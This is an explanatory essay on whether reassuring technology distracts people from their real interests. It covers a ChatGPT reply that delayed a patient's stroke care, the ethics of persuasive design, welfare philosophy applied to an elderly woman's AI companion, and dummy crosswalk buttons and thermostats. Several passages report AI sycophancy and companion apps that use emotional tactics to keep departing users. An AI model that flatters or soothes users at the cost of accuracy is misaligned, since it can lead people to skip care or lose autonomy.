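# Can AI and robots be designed to reassure people in ways that distract them from their real interests?

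## What reassuring technology does and when it can harm

Many devices and programs reduce people's worry. A home monitor displays a normal heart rate, an alarm pendant puts a call centre one press away, a chatbot answers a frightened question at night, and a care robot keeps a lonely person company. This comfort is usually welcome and often good for the person who gets it, but people can feel better without being better off. The question is whether designers can build machines, on purpose or without noticing, that reassure people in ways that distract them from their real interests, such as a doctor's visit they need, a friendship they would otherwise keep up, or a complaint that would get something fixed. A person's real interests are what is good for that person, which can differ from what feels good or what they ask for at the moment. Philosophers disagree about what makes something good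 for a person.

*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from a Swiss hospital. A 63-year-old man had bouts of double vision in the days after a catheter procedure for an irregular heartbeat. The specialist who had treated him called the symptoms a harmless after-effect and advised him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency room if they came back. When they did, the man already suspected a stroke, but he hoped ChatGPT would give him a milder explanation and save him the trip. He asked whether visual disturbance was possible after the procedure. ChatGPT said it was, and added that in most cases such disturbances pass on their own. Relieved, he stayed at home for about 24 hours, until a third episode made him call an ambulance. The doctors ultimately diagnosed a transient ischemic attack (TIA),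 a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain.

He went home two days later with no lasting damage, and the scans showed no stroke. But the delay left him without protection during dangerous hours. According to *Patient delay in TIA* (Dolmans, Hoes and colleagues, 2018), the risk of a full stroke is highest in the first 48 hours, and urgent treatment cuts it substantially. ChatGPT had also advised him to tell his doctor, which he did not do. When Saenger and colleagues asked it more bluntly whether the symptom could be a stroke, it warned against delaying care. The two answers differed because the questions were worded differently, not because of anything in the man's condition.

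This case involves one patient and an early model, GPT-3.5, so it shows how this can happen but not how often. Doctors can also give misplaced reassurance. The specialist had reassured the man before the model did. In interviews for *Service factors causing delay in specialist assessment for TIA and minor stroke*, a patient whose arm and leg had stopped working recalled that her doctor had blamed shingles and told her she would be fine.

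### Reassurance and persuasive technology

Reassurance is a signal that lowers a person's worry or distress, whether or not it is true. The signal can be a sentence, a green light, a number on a screen or the weight of a pendant round the neck. Clinicians tend to use the word for what a practitioner says and does to reduce a patient's concerns, a modern definition that *Patient-centered consultations for persons with musculoskeletal conditions* traces to work by Linton and colleagues in 2008. Later researchers split this into gathering information, building a relationship, generic reassurance (telling the patient not to worry) and cognitive reassurance (explaining why). *Developing and testing a measure of consultation-based reassurance* quotes Linton as saying that reassurance succeeds only if the patient's behaviour, understanding or thoughts change, so making the patient feel better is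 not enough.

Policymakers have been less careful. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *It's no good but at least I've always got it round my neck*, studied pendant alarms and home heart monitors in Britain, where the government had promoted such equipment since the mid-2000s, partly to give people peace of mind. They found that policymakers treated reassurance as a good in itself, separate from the danger people needed reassuring about, and that researchers studying assistive technology mostly assumed the benefit.

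Reassuring devices are a kind of persuasive technology, which is designed to change what people believe, feel or do. B. J. Fogg, a behaviour scientist at Stanford University, gave the field its first definitions. In *Persuasive Computers* (1998), he defined persuasion as an attempt to shape, reinforce or change "behaviors, feelings, or thoughts" about something. By this definition, calming someone down is persuasion even if the person then does nothing differently. On his web page *Persuasive Technology*, Fogg excludes coercion.

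The definition depends on intent. In Fogg's example, a rainstorm makes people buy umbrellas but doesn't persuade them, because there is no intent behind it. Fogg argued that machines have no intentions of their own either, so the intent must come from the designer, from whoever gives the device to someone else, or from a user who adopts it to change their own attitudes or habits. A pendant alarm can involve all three, since its maker builds it to give security, the local council issues it for the same reason, and the wearer puts it on to feel safe. The man with double vision comes close to the last of these. Nobody designed ChatGPT to keep him out of hospital, but he went to it looking for calm and got it.

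The field spread from academia to industry. By the time MIT Technology Review (2010) profiled Fogg, he was consulting for companies and had taught many people who went on to work at Facebook and Google. He traced the habit of checking Facebook to the need to belong.

In 1999, Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander proposed eight principles for designers of persuasive technology. Under these principles, the designers' motives and intended outcomes must be ones that would be acceptable if no machine were involved. Designers are responsible for every reasonably predictable outcome. Two principles protect privacy. Designers should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, unless disclosure would seriously undermine an otherwise ethical goal. The technology must not misinform, and designers should never try to persuade anyone of something they themselves would not consent to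 be persuaded of.

The ban on misinforming applies most directly to comfort. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander imagined a bathroom scale that shows a teenage girl less than her true weight, to lower her risk of an eating disorder. They ruled it out despite its kind purpose, largely because she may stop trusting any such device once she discovers the deception. They applied the same rule to a false appearance of control, which would cover a dummy button. The disclosure rule is less strict because it has an exception, so the two rules can conflict. A false comfort that works only while the user is unaware of it could qualify for the disclosure exception and still break the rule on accuracy. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander treated the principles as something like risk factors, so a design becomes more suspect the more of them it violates.

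### From signal to outcome

Reassurance affects a person's interests in several steps. A signal reaches the person and changes how they feel. That feeling changes whether they take an action such as seeing a doctor, ringing a friend or lodging a complaint, which in turn changes how things turn out. Each step can fail, and the consequences depend on which one does.

Reassuring signals do not always make people feel reassured. *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient* followed patients after a first consultation and found that their immediate fall in anxiety was unrelated to the type or amount of reassurance the doctor gave. A week later, patients whose doctors had offered a plan as reassurance had, if anything, become more anxious. These findings are correlations, and doctors may well say more to patients they expect to do badly, but the findings count against the idea that more reassurance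 makes patients calmer. Equipment can also fail to reassure. Harry, a man with learning difficulties whom Lynch and colleagues visited, had an alarm box beside his television that went off for reasons he could not work out, and it left him wondering whether somebody was trying to reach him. In the Swiss case, the specialist's explanation did not satisfy the patient but the chatbot's did, so he stayed at home.

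Feeling reassured may also leave a person's behaviour unchanged. Arthur, a man in his eighties in the same British study, wore his pendant everywhere, including to football matches far out of range of the base unit. He said he knew it could not summon anyone from there, but it comforted him anyway. Since he could not have reached the call centre with it, the comfort did not replace any help the pendant could have brought. It is harder to tell whether reassurance took the place of help one night at home, when he woke at one o'clock struggling to breathe and did not press his working alarm. Arthur explained that he had had such attacks before and had got his breath back, and he might have waited just as long without a pendant.

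The link between action and outcome depends on whether something is wrong. Staying at home does no harm if nothing is wrong, and it saves a tiring and possibly expensive trip, but it does harm if something is wrong and treatment would have helped. It therefore matters whether the reassurance depends on the facts. Reassurance is informative when people get it more often if things are well than if they are not. Dennis, one of the heart patients, sent in his blood pressure and weight every morning, and a nurse rang if there was a major change. A day without a call was therefore evidence that his readings had not changed much. He would have learned nothing from a signal that stayed the same whatever his readings were, even if it had felt just as reassuring.

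Who is to blame for a harmful design, and how to remedy it, depend partly on how the design came about. In some cases the designer plans to gain from the user's loss. Fogg listed the winners and losers of several dubious designs, including a slot machine that uses animation and narration to make gambling more compelling. The manufacturer and the casino gain, while the player loses money and time. A reassuring version would be a monitoring service that keeps its status light green so that worried customers go on paying. Fogg conceded that such tallies are highly subjective and that guessing at intentions is difficult.

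Probably more often, nobody intends the harm. A company optimises for answers that people like, and people like being told that things are fine, including some who need to hear otherwise. Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, is one such harm. Fogg's definition, read strictly, would exclude it because no one intended the change in behaviour. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's rule about predictable outcomes does cover it, because it is easy to predict that people who ask a chatbot about symptoms will sometimes act on the answer.

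Much comfort is harmless. Arthur at the football is the clearest example. Dennis's morning readings did more than comfort him, because a nurse was also watching the numbers. An account of harmful reassurance that condemned either man's equipment would be wrong.

### A simple model of the net effect

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the same comfort can help or harm. Let p be the chance that a person has a real problem, L the loss they avoid by acting on it, c the burden of acting, and b the value of the comfort. Reassurance makes people less likely to act, lowering the chance by d when there is a problem and by e when there is none.

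Three things then happen on average. The person gains b. With probability 1−p there was no problem, and they save the cost c a fraction e more often. With probability p there was one, and they forgo the benefit of acting, L−c, a fraction d more often. So:

Net effect = b + (1−p)·e·c − p·d·(L−c)

Suppose one person in fifty has a real problem (p = 0.02), L = 1000, c = 10 and b = 2, and reassurance cuts needless action by 30 percentage points (e = 0.3). Uninformative reassurance also cuts needed action by 30 points, while informative reassurance cuts it by only 5.

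| | Uninformative (d = 0.3) | Informative (d = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | +2.00 | +2.00 |
| Needless action avoided | +2.94 | +2.94 |
| Needed action forgone | −5.94 | −0.99 |
| Net effect | −1.00 | +3.95 |

With the other numbers held fixed, the sign changes when d is about 0.25.

When reassurance carries no information, d equals e and the formula reduces to b − e·(p·L − c). The bracket is the average value of acting for someone who cannot tell whether they have a problem. In the example it is 20 − 10 = 10, so acting is a good bet, and talking people out of it at random loses them 3 on average, more than they gain from the comfort. If the chance of a problem falls to one in two hundred, acting becomes a bad bet and the same reassurance yields +3.5. Uninformative comfort can therefore help a person who worries about things not worth acting on, but harm someone whose problem is more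 likely. Saenger and colleagues also worry that a cautious chatbot may send too many people to hospital and that a soothing one may keep people at home who should go.

A satisfaction survey records only b. Both products in the table score 2, though their effects on users differ by almost 5. Per thousand users, the uninformative one leads six people with a real problem not to act when they otherwise would have. A survey can easily miss those six among the 994 others, about 294 of whom were spared a pointless trip. Even the six may rate the product highly. The Swiss patient, questioned after his diagnosis, still called the chatbot's answer a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment", and found the doctors' explanations partly incomprehensible. For a related reason, Fogg wanted his field to measure behaviour, which researchers can observe without relying on what people report about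 themselves.

The relevant behaviour for the model, though, is whether people with a real problem still act on it. Time spent with a product may not even track b. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) reports research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School on companion apps that used emotional tactics to hold on to users who were leaving. People stayed longer but did not enjoy it more.

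The model covers only one signal on one occasion, but some people come back to ask again. It also assumes that acting always averts the loss. Its p and L are easier to estimate for a stroke than for a friendship that fades over two years. Finally, it gives comfort the same value whether or not the comforting message is true, which is inconsistent with some accounts of a good life.

### ELIZA and the first objections

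People argued about comfort from conversational programs long before persuasive technology was a field. In *ELIZA* (1966), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a program he had written that held typed conversations. ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranking one, split the sentence according to a template attached to that word, and reassembled the pieces into a reply. Any sentence of the form "I am X" could become "How long have you been X?", whatever X meant. If ELIZA found no keyword, it produced a stock phrase or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

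ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who lets the client lead. Weizenbaum chose the role because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without looking ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist asks to hear about boats, the patient assumes the question has a purpose. That assumption, Weizenbaum wrote, helps the speaker keep a "sense of being heard and understood". The speaker then credits the other party with knowledge and insight that came entirely from the speaker. In the terms of the chain, ELIZA delivered a signal and a feeling without any understanding.

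Weizenbaum found the effect stronger than he had expected. He later recalled that his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could continue the conversation in private. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* retells the story and quotes his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, where he wrote that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist and former collaborator, instead promoted computer therapy, and the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of booths where people could talk to a computer therapist for a few dollars a session. Weizenbaum detested the idea, and argued in the book that there are tasks computers ought not to do, whether or not they can.

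John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent". He replied that using programs as psychotherapists "would be moral if it would cure people". This test judges a program by its outcomes, much like the net-effect formula, and a program can fail it as easily as pass. A secretary's wish for privacy with ELIZA, for example, is evidence of a feeling but not of a cure. Weizenbaum would have kept computers away from some tasks even if the patients got better, an objection that no value of b, L or c in the model can express.

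## What counts as a person's real interests, and who decides

McCarthy's test for a computer therapist, whether it cures people, works best where everyone agrees on what a cure is. The Swiss patient wanted to avoid a stroke, and every plausible theory of welfare counts that as good for him. The benefit of company is harder to judge. Suppose a woman named Ruth is 74, widowed and living alone. She talks for two hours every evening to an AI companion, a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. She knows it is software. She used to sing in a choir on Thursdays but no longer goes. When her daughter worries, Ruth says the companion is enough. Whether the companion distracts her from her real interests depends on what is good for her, and people disagree both about that and about whose judgement should count.

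### Pleasure, desires and objective goods

Philosophers use the word well-being for whatever is good for a person in itself. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains that wealth does not qualify because it is valuable only as a means to other things. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three families (hedonist, desire-based and objective-list), a division that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* calls standard.

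Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for a person in itself and only pain is bad. On this view, if Ruth enjoys her evenings, they are good for her, whether she is talking to a person or a machine. A hedonist can still object to the companion, but only because it will deprive her of more pleasure than it gives. Perhaps the choir would have made her happier over the next ten years, or the company will close the service and leave her grieving.

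Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. In the usual version, she must actually get it, not just believe she has. If Ruth wants a conversation at nine in the evening, she has one, but if she wants somebody to care about her, she doesn't have that, however cared for she feels. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes Parfit's definition, which concerns what would best fulfil a person's desires throughout their life, so a forty-year wish to sing with other people could outweigh tonight's wish to stay in.

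Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Their lists commonly include friendship and knowledge, and many also include pleasure. On this view, Ruth's comfort is good for her, but she may lack other goods without noticing. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) collects features of human relationships that scholars find lacking in relationships with AI, including mutual self-disclosure, a long shared history, and negotiation and sacrifice. The paper attributes the thin shared history to chatbots' limited memory. Engineers can extend that memory, but a program with nothing to lose cannot sacrifice anything for Ruth.

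An objective-list theorist need not conclude that the companion is worthless. *Social Robotics and the Good Life* (Loh and Loh, 2023) summarises a chapter by the philosopher Eva Weber-Guskar, who holds that a bond with the chatbot Replika is not comparable to one between humans. But she does not think the lack of emotional mutuality is reason enough to reject such bonds in general.

### The experience machine as an argument

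The best-known argument against hedonism comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. In 1974 he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. In his 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces, users enter for life and forget that they have done so. Everyone else has the same offer, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. Nozick expected most people to refuse. The argument runs as follows:

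1. If only experiences matter to how well a life goes, a more pleasant life in the machine is better for a person than an ordinary life outside it.
2. Most people would refuse to enter.
3. The best explanation for their refusal is that contact with reality is good for a person in itself.
4. So experiences are probably not all that matters.

The conclusion is only probable, because a majority can value something that isn't valuable. If it holds, it counts against hedonism and every other theory on which only mental states matter. Desire theorists usually think their view avoids this objection, since most people want to live in the real world and the machine would frustrate that desire. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a minority want to enter the machine, and a desire theorist has to say that those people would be better off inside.

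Critics have focused on the third premise. People may refuse because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates the bias with experiments in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random. Only about 10 per cent swapped when they had the chance, although far more must have received the item they liked less.

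De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the starting point of the experience machine thought experiment. He asked undergraduates to imagine that they had been living in the machine all along because of a mix-up, and to say whether they wanted to unplug. He told some of them nothing about their real lives, others that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, and others that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

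The reversal makes the machine the familiar option, so it may shift the bias towards the machine rather than remove it. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, looked for a neutral starting point. His students advised a stranger named Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half outside it, and now had to settle in one or the other. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences had come from the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, kept Boris but stipulated that he would be equally happy either way.

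*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports a later pair of surveys on how much of reality's appeal comes from the people in it. One group considered an offer of a permanent place in a private machine with no other real people. A second group considered the same offer but also read that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and were out of reach.

| Scenario | Respondents | Chose reality |
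|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original offer (Weijers) | 79 students | 84% |
| Already inside, real life not described (The Chronicle of Higher Education on De Brigard) | 24 students | 54% |
| Already inside, real life in prison | 24 students | 13% |
| Already inside, real life rich in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| Boris, machine far more enjoyable (Rowland on Weijers) | about 80 students | about 45% |
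| Boris, equally happy either way (Rowland) | 81 online | 90% |
| Private machine (Weijers) | 140 online | 58% |
| Private machine, family and friends already gone (Weijers) | 101 online | 32% |

De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they know, whether virtual or real. But the Monaco result comes from only 24 students, and he never asked any group Nozick's original question. The philosopher Basil Smith also objected that people who unplugged would lose everyone they knew inside. Weijers accepts that Smith's own experiments show this could have inflated the apparent status quo bias. In Weijers's work, support for the machine rose by 40 percentage points between Nozick's scenario and Boris's. Removing distractions such as fear of a malfunction accounted for 16 points, and choosing for a stranger instead of oneself accounted for 12. Splitting the stranger's past evenly between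 machine and reality, the most direct correction for status quo bias, added only the remaining 12.

Rowland objects that in both studies the machine usually offered more pleasure than reality. Someone can think that reality matters and still choose the machine if reality is miserable enough, which would explain why 87 per cent of De Brigard's students stayed inside to avoid prison but only 50 per cent stayed when the alternative was Monaco. When Rowland made the pleasure equal, 73 of his 81 respondents chose reality. He didn't offer "it makes no difference" as an answer, but he asked for reasons, and only one of the 73 said that it made none. His study still has what philosophers call the freebie problem. Respondents gave up no pleasure by choosing reality, so even someone who was nearly sure that only pleasure matters had reason to choose it, in case reality matters too.

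The experiments do not decisively support either Nozick or the hedonists. Most people seem to value reality somewhat and to be willing to give it up for enough pleasure. Much of what they value in it seems to be other people, since support for entering the private machine rose from 42 to 68 per cent when respondents' families and friends had already gone. This is relevant to Ruth, who has fewer people left to lose. In the first of these surveys, respondents who had felt depressed for more of the past week were also more inclined to enter, though Weijers had tested many variables and had not yet corrected for that.

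Ruth, however, is not in a tank and knows what she is talking to, so a closer comparison is the pill that Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven substituted for the machine. It improves how people feel without changing what they perceive, and 53 per cent chose it, compared with 29 per cent for the machine. A user who mistakes a chatbot's flattery for honest judgement is in a worse position, closer to that of a businessman imagined by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. He is happy, but his family and colleagues are only pretending to love and respect him, for their own gain. Many readers think his life goes worse than that of a man whose family really loves him, even though the two lives feel the same.

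### Sætra's argument against judging robots by pleasure

The philosopher Robert Sparrow has used the experience machine to argue against robot companions, and Sætra (2020) builds a whole argument on it in *First, They Came for the Old and Demented*. Sætra thinks the usual case for social robots, which are designed to draw social or emotional responses from people, rests on two propositions. The first is that carers should use any therapeutic device that improves a patient's mental and physical well-being. The second is that society should, all else being equal, improve the well-being of as many people as possible.

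If well-being means the balance of pleasure over pain, these propositions support giving a robot seal to a person with dementia who believes it is alive. They would also support robots that bring up children and robots that replace spouses, provided everyone reported being happier. Sætra sees no reason, on this view, to keep anyone out of Nozick's experience machine, and he takes that as a sign that pleasure and pain are the wrong measure. He proposes adding what Nozick called side constraints, individual rights that nobody may override to increase total well-being, and he includes a right not to be deceived.

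The two propositions lead to the machine less easily than Sætra suggests. Hedonists can reject any robot that gives less pleasure than a human visitor would, and Sætra notes that researchers often compare robots with real animals or with no intervention, but seldom with people. He also grants that he equates well-being with happiness for the sake of argument. Someone who includes friendship on an objective list of goods can accept both propositions without accepting the machine. The argument does succeed against anyone who would judge a care robot only by whether patients smile, because smiles don't measure what a patient fails to notice.

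Sætra's treatment of deception is harder to apply to Ruth. He distinguishes full deception, in which a person believes that the machine is alive, from partial deception, in which she knows that it isn't but cannot help responding as if it were. He argues that anyone who thinks deception is never justified must oppose all social robots. If a ban that broad were extended to chatbots, it would protect Ruth from something she fully understands. Sætra concedes that refusing a robot has a real downside when the patient would otherwise get no care.

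### Informed desires and adaptive preferences

A desire theorist can criticise some of Ruth's choices without appealing to goods she doesn't care about. In the 1980s the American philosopher Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of her would want her actual self to want. His example was Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill far from home and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk will make him worse. If he knew this, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead. Lonnie craves milk partly because it is familiar, so his craving resembles a request for reassurance.

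Developers often tune systems to revealed preferences, meaning what users click on or rate highly. In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) contrast these with ideal preferences, which people would have if they were fully informed and had time to think clearly. They say revealed preferences are easier to optimise for but are a remote proxy for what people care about more deeply.

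A better-informed Ruth would know how the company makes its money, how people like her feel after three years with a companion, and what the Thursday choir would be like next month. She might go back to the choir, or she might remember why she left and stay away. The difficulty with Railton's account is that nobody can consult this better-informed Ruth, and her daughter will be tempted to imagine a Ruth who shares the daughter's own view.

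Adaptive preferences raise a different worry, about where a want came from. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster took the idea from the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's wants shrink to fit what he can get, without his deciding or noticing. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting hardship learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so their contentment hides how little they have. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers but only about one widow in forty described their health as poor or indifferent, though Sen did not think the widows were healthier. The political theorist Steven Lukes argued similarly that power can shape what people want so that they never complain.

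Martha Nussbaum developed these ideas by listing capabilities that every person should have. She described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who had no reliable clean water and apparently did not think they were being wronged. They had accepted their conditions because they saw no alternative, and they began to demand better after a government programme taught them about their situation and their rights.

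Ruth's "it's enough" could be like that. Suppose she began to say the companion was enough only after her closest friends had died and the evening bus to the choir had stopped running. That timing would suggest that her wishes had shrunk to fit what was left. She could have adapted in this way even if she was fully informed, so the two tests can give different answers. One practical check is to bring back the option. If the bus returned and Ruth tried the choir for a month but still preferred her evenings at home, there would be much less reason to suspect that she had merely adapted. Some doubt would remain, because years of staying in can reduce a person's confidence as well as her interest.

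An adapted preference is still a preference, and satisfying it still feels good. Without the companion, Ruth would still have no bus, and her evening would be worse. If she has learned to want less, giving her more options is usually a better remedy than taking the companion away.

### The case for leaving her alone

Ruth is an adult, and she understands the machine. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is never sufficient reason to force her to do or not do something, partly because she knows and cares about her circumstances far more than any official does. Ruth remembers her evenings before the machine, which her daughter knows about only from two phone calls a week.

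Ruth also appears to meet the three conditions of valid consent that Manzini and colleagues take from medical ethics. She has the capacity to decide, nobody is controlling her choice, and she knows the relevant facts. Mill made an exception for people who would sell themselves into slavery, since they give up all their later choices. That exception might cover Nozick's machine but not a monthly subscription that Ruth can cancel tomorrow.

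The charge of adaptive preference is also easy to abuse. Monks, some novelists and many contented dog owners live with little company, and few observers tell them that their wishes have shrunk. Observers tend to say this about people who are old, poor or disabled, whose word others already discount. Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, warned that once somebody claims to speak for a person's truer self, he can overrule her in the name of her own wishes. Informed-desire accounts make it possible to do this. The surveys don't help the critic either, because 58 per cent of respondents choosing to stay out of a machine is no reason to keep out the other 42 per cent. Finally, many people think that running one's own life is valuable even when one runs it badly. On that view, Ruth is entitled to make her own choice even if it is a mistake.

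One reply is to look at what people later regret. If Ruth looks back at 80 and wishes she had kept up the choir, the criticism is her own. But regret is unreliable evidence. People regret reasonable gambles that went wrong, while someone who has fully adapted may never regret anything. A person with dementia who dies believing that the robot seal was alive won't either. Regret would be stronger evidence if it were common among people who had relied on a companion and rare among similar people who had not.

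Somebody could also ask Ruth in advance, by telling her what is known about long-term use, helping her try an alternative, and seeing whether she still endorses her choice. Her continued use alone would not show that she endorses it, because Manzini and colleagues argue that emotional dependence can weaken a user's ability to make free and informed decisions. A companion built to make leaving painful would keep its users whether or not they approved of it on reflection.

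The most persuasive reply concerns harm that the person would recognise. The Swiss patient praised the chatbot's answer even after his diagnosis, so looking for regret or dissatisfaction would not have revealed the problem. But he had wanted to avoid a stroke all along, and a day without treatment put that aim at risk. We can say this without imposing anyone else's values on him. The same would be true of Ruth if she wanted above all to stay close to her grandchildren and her evenings with the companion had crowded out their calls.

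None of these replies applies to an adult who knows the facts, has real alternatives, and still prefers the machine after several years. In her case, the objection to interfering succeeds. It is a weaker objection to regulating the company, because a rule that makes the company disclose how the product works, or forbids it to make leaving painful, does not overrule any of Ruth's choices.

### Criteria for relationships with AI assistants

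In a paper presented at the 2024 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, Manzini and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, propose a minimum standard for relationships between people and AI assistants. They leave each user to decide what kind of relationship, if any, to have above that minimum. They take four values from human relationships, and these values also appear in the longer *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024).

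The first of these, benefit, creates a presumption against a relationship whose burdens consistently outweigh its benefits, though a relationship need not always do a person good. Flourishing concerns whether the relationship lets people develop into who they want to be over the longer run. Autonomy requires that people act on their own motives, and valid consent is a practical test of this. Care means attending to another's needs. Since the assistant presumably feels no concern for anyone, this duty falls on its developers.

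These criteria would catch problems that a satisfaction survey misses. An assistant that always agrees with Ruth might please her every evening and still fail on flourishing, because she would have fewer occasions to question her assumptions. It might also leave her less patient with people who disagree with her. The paper's practical advice includes not designing assistants to create emotional dependence, for example by having them tell users "I missed you."

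The four values can conflict, though, and Manzini and colleagues give no rule for ranking them. If Ruth, at 74, does not want to develop, respecting her autonomy may require not trying to promote her flourishing. The researchers come close to accepting this, since they do not think every user should want an assistant for self-improvement. They worry that developers who serve only short-term wants will never build anything for the users who do want one. They also acknowledge that they draw on Western traditions, and that other cultures may have different views of what makes a relationship appropriate.

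### A working standard

A standard for judging particular technologies has to be usable by people who disagree about welfare. One workable standard is that reassurance works against a person's real interests when it leads her to lose something that, if she understood the technology and had a decent alternative, she would value more than the comfort. The condition about understanding comes from Railton, and the condition about alternatives addresses the concerns of Elster and Sen. The person's own judgment remains decisive, as Mill would want. When she can no longer give it, as in advanced dementia, others have to infer it from what she valued before and how she responds now, with much less certainty.

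Informed-desire theorists can accept this standard almost unchanged. Other desire theorists will accept it when the person already wants what she is losing, but will object to counting wishes she would have only if she knew more. Hedonists will find it a useful rule of thumb, since people often know what would make them happier, but will reject it when the person loses only a truth that would never have affected how she felt. Objective-list theorists will say it identifies real harms but misses others, such as the harm to Ruth if she had no friends but was informed, contented and did not consider that a loss. Sætra would add that deceiving someone can wrong her even if she loses nothing by it. Anti-paternalists can accept the standard as a description of harm but still deny that it entitles anyone to switch off Ruth's companion.

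## Simple devices: dummy buttons, home monitors and symptom checkers

Some simple devices make people feel they have control when they don't, and others indicate that all is well when it isn't. It is usually easy to say what a person could lose from this false comfort, such as a few seconds at the kerb, a warmer office or an earlier trip to hospital.

### The illusion of control

In *The Illusion of Control*, the psychologist Ellen Langer (1975) gave false control its name and defined it as an expectation of personal success higher than the objective odds justify. She predicted that it would appear when a game of pure chance has features of a game of skill, such as competition, choice, familiarity and involvement. In one study, people cut cards against an opponent who seemed either confident or nervous. In another, some people chose their own lottery ticket and others were given one.

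Clark and Wohl (2021) describe Langer's study of involvement, in which some lottery ticket holders took part over several days and others did everything at once. On the day of the draw, Langer offered to swap their tickets for ones in a lottery with obviously better odds. Sixty-four per cent of those involved over several days kept their original ticket, compared with 32 per cent of the others. The feeling of control led more people to turn down a better chance of winning.

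*The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, quotes a 1995 article by Anton Kühberger and colleagues, who tried to replicate this work in four experiments and failed each time. Bar-Hillel and Neter found a different reason why people keep their lottery tickets, which is to avoid the regret they would feel if a ticket they gave away won. Fewer than half of their students would exchange a ticket for another one plus a little money, but over 90 per cent would exchange a pen on the same terms. Control conditions ruled out the idea that the students overrated their own ticket's chances.

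Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that people have taken Langer's work as evidence that even trivial or illusory choice is good for us. In their own 17 experiments, choosing rarely made people feel more likely to win unless it actually improved their chances.

A dummy button may still give comfort. Langer told CNN that "doing something typically feels better than doing nothing", which could be true even if the person pressing judges the odds correctly. But a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an experiment, and the lottery experiments are less convincing than their fame suggests.

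### Crossings, lifts and thermostats

New York has the best-documented dummy buttons. Luo (2004), in *For Exercise in New York Futility, Push Button*, reported that more than 2,500 of the city's 3,250 pedestrian buttons did nothing. Engineers began installing them around 1964 as working controls, not placebos. Where a minor street met a main road, the main road kept its green light until a pedestrian pressed the button or a car arrived on the minor street. As traffic grew, cars on the minor streets kept triggering the lights anyway, and computers took over the timing.

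By the late 1980s, New York City had switched off most of its crosswalk buttons. It left them in place, with signs telling people to push them, because removing them would have cost about $1 million. A New York Times survey of more than 30 intersections found one button that worked. Years later, CNN reported that about 100 of the city's roughly 1,000 remaining buttons worked.

The claim that crossing buttons do nothing has since spread to cities where it is less true. CNN lists Seattle among the cities with placebo crossings, but the Seattle Department of Transportation's *One Push of the Button Will Do* (2010) explains that most of its buttons do affect the signal cycle, and that one press is enough. London's transport authority says that pressing the button triggers the green man in most cases. At some crossings the light changes anyway, but the press still switches on features for people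 with visual impairments. Boston is more like New York. CBS News' *Most Crosswalk Buttons In Downtown Boston Don't Do Anything* reports that most of the downtown signals run on a fixed schedule.

A spokesman for the American elevator industry told CNN that passengers cannot make the doors close any faster with the "close door" button. This is because the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires doors to stay open long enough for someone on crutches or in a wheelchair to get in. Firefighters and maintenance workers can override the delay with a key or code. The button is more likely to work in other countries.

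Dummy thermostats differ from both because the people who install them know they don't work. Donald Prather, of a trade association for air-conditioning contractors, told CNN that they were installed to quiet "a constant complainer". As a trainee, he was sent to calibrate a thermostat that wasn't connected to anything. When he asked why, his colleagues panicked and asked whether he had told the occupant.

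It is unclear how common such thermostats are. The Prindle Institute (2016), an ethics centre, cites a survey in which 51 of 70 employers had installed them and service calls had fallen by more than 75 per cent. 99% Invisible's *User Illusion* gives estimates ranging from a few per cent to 90 per cent of office thermostats, though the highest came from a single technician. It also mentions buildings that use white-noise generators to imitate the hum of a fan.

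The fall in service calls could mean the workers feel better. Robert Bean, of an American society of heating engineers, says some people tolerate more discomfort when they believe they control the temperature. But the fall could also mean workers have stopped reporting a fault. If the heating on a floor is failing and everyone is turning a disconnected dial, the landlord hears about it later. So a dummy thermostat, unlike a dummy lift button, can take the place of a useful complaint. The lift doors will close anyway when the time is up.

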